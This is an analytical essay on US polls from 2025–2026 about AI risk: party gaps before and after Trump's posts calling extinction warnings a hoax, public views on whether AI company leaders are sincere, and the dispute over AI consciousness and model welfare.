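Trump posted on the second of the poll's three days. In principle, this allows a comparison between people who answered on 13 September and people who answered on 15 September, because the pollster chose the dates without knowing what Trump would do. Suppose that the interviews were spread evenly and that a third of respondents were Trump voters. Each day would then include about 230 of them, and the margin of error for a difference between two days would be:

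1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / 230) ≈ 9 percentage points

A change of 4 or 5 points among Trump voters would be a large effect for a few social media posts, but it would be impossible to tell from chance. People who answer a survey on its first day may also differ from those who answer on its last.

### Party gaps before and after the posts

The table lists questions on which pollsters reported results by party between August 2025 and October 2026. Figures for 13–15 September compare Harris and Trump voters.

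| Date | What people said | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (Ipsos) | AI is bad for humanity | 49% | 49% | 0 |
| August 2025 (Ipsos) | AI may risk the future of humankind | 65% | 58% | 7 |
| June 2026 (Ipsos) | Doubt that rapid growth in AI use is mainly good for the country | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| June 2026 (Ipsos) | Concerned about the increased use of AI | 80% | 71% | 9 |
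| 13–15 September 2026 (Politico) | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| 24–28 September 2026 (AP-NORC) | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| October 2026 (Ipsos) | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| October 2026 (Ipsos) | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |

No question appears twice, so a difference between two rows may come from the wording. Ipsos's three questions about whether AI is good or bad overall are the most comparable. On these, the gap between the parties was zero in August 2025, 15 points in June 2026 and 16 points in October. Unless differences in wording mask a change, the parties moved apart before the president called the warnings a hoax, and hardly any further in the weeks after.

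Other polls also suggest that the partisan gap opened between 2025 and 2026. EPIC, an energy research institute at the University of Chicago, ran a poll in 2025. Its report, *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, describes no large partisan divide over whether AI would do more harm than good. For example, 30% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans expected it to hurt them personally. Pew's series, which keeps its question wording the same, had the parties level in 2025 and Democrats ahead by 7 points in June 2026.

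But a president can also influence his party's views gradually. Trump had revoked a Biden administration order on AI oversight when he returned to office in 2025 and had resisted regulation since, so supporters who followed politics closely had encountered his position many times before September. The early widening of the gap is evidence against a sudden effect of the hoax posts, but it is consistent with a slow effect of party leadership and with Democrats distrusting the people now in charge of AI.

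The evidence on extinction fits a sudden effect somewhat better. In mid-September, 43% of Harris voters and 34% of Trump voters called the risk significant or thought destruction was almost certain. In October, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The gap was 9 points in September and 16 in October. The difference came mostly from the Republican side, as would be expected if Republicans took their cue from the president.

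That is the best evidence in these polls that the posts changed opinion, but it is weak. If each poll had about 700 people on each side, the margin of error for a change in the gap would be about 7 points, as large as the change itself. "High risk" may also sound stronger than "significant risk", and Republicans may be more reluctant than Democrats to choose strong words about AI. In addition, not all 2024 Trump voters call themselves Republicans.

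The widest gap in the table, 22 points, comes from the AP-NORC poll two weeks after the posts. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports no earlier answers to the question, so the gap could be older than September. More than half of Republicans still said that AI was developing too fast, while the president was arguing that slowing down would help China. In August 2025, 67% of Republicans had already told Ipsos that they opposed placing fewer restrictions on how companies develop and use AI, compared with 76% of Democrats.

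In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI, and the Los Angeles Times reported that 67% of respondents disapproved. Asked which party would do a better job on AI, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% said neither could do a good job. Elite cues depend on leaders whom people are willing to follow, and a large part of the public doesn't seem to have such a leader on AI.

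### Whether people think the company heads are sincere

Politico also asked why AI leaders say the technology could ultimately kill humanity. About half of respondents thought the leaders believed their warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

People can distrust the leaders of AI companies and still think their warnings are sincere. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in these leaders, while in the other poll 50% believed that they mean what they say about the danger. If both polls describe the same public, at least 24% of adults hold both views, since the two figures add up to 124%.

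Earlier answers about motives help explain how people can hold both views. In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted more power and wanted to replace workers, and smaller majorities thought they also wanted scientific and medical advances. Someone who thinks a company wants power can easily believe that its head is frightened of what it is building. In the same poll, two thirds doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, and these people were especially likely to expect AI to eliminate jobs. That fits the idea that people fear AI more when they distrust whoever controls it. But Democrats and independents mostly doubted the government, while Republicans were divided, so party could explain some of the link.

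Trump and Vance described the companies' motives in opposite ways. Trump, criticizing the companies' business sense, asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. In the model that Young and de-Wit tested, a claim against the speaker's own interest is more persuasive, so anyone who accepted Trump's description would have a reason to take the warnings seriously. Vance's "Trojan horse" remark implies that the companies expect to benefit from regulation, which is a reason to discount what they say.

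The marketing answer in Politico's poll doesn't cover Vance's suspicion that the companies want rules that would keep out smaller competitors, so the 26% could be too low an estimate of how many people doubt the leaders' motives. While 63% of adults saw a moderate or greater risk, only about half thought the leaders sincere, so at least 13% saw the risk without saying that the leaders believed their own warnings. These people must have had other reasons for worrying about AI.

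### The dispute over machine feelings

Company leaders also disagreed in public about whether AI systems might have experiences that matter. Earlier in 2026, Amodei suggested that an AI model might be conscious. The New York Sun's *Anthropic CEO Suggests AI Model May Be Conscious Amid Growing Public Distrust* (2026) linked his remark to falling trust and cited a poll in which 79% of Americans favoured government regulation of AI. People could favour regulation whether they found Amodei's suggestion plausible, absurd or cynical, so the poll doesn't measure what they thought of it.

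In October, Anthropic adopted a rule against cruelty to its models. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, objected to treating the welfare of AI systems as something to protect. In September, several rival company heads had agreed with one another on extinction, and the president had contradicted them. On machine welfare, the companies themselves disagreed, so a person who trusted the industry's leaders would not know which of them to follow.

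The reported results of the autumn polls cover danger, jobs, regulation and the pace of development. They don't measure reactions to Anthropic's rule or Suleyman's objections, so the dispute's effect on belief in machine sentience is unknown. The June poll of registered voters, taken before the dispute, found almost no difference between the parties on legal rights for AI. If politicians take sides over AI welfare, repeating that question would show whether a party gap opens. The answer would be easier to interpret than the results on extinction, where a gap already existed.

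Pollsters could also usefully adapt Politico's question about sincerity to claims about AI consciousness. If people judge a speaker by what he stands to gain, more than 26% should call Amodei's hint about consciousness marketing, because the hint, unlike a call to slow down, does not threaten his company's sales. Pollsters would need to ask about Suleyman's motives too, since a company may seem to gain by denying that its AI has feelings as well as by claiming it.
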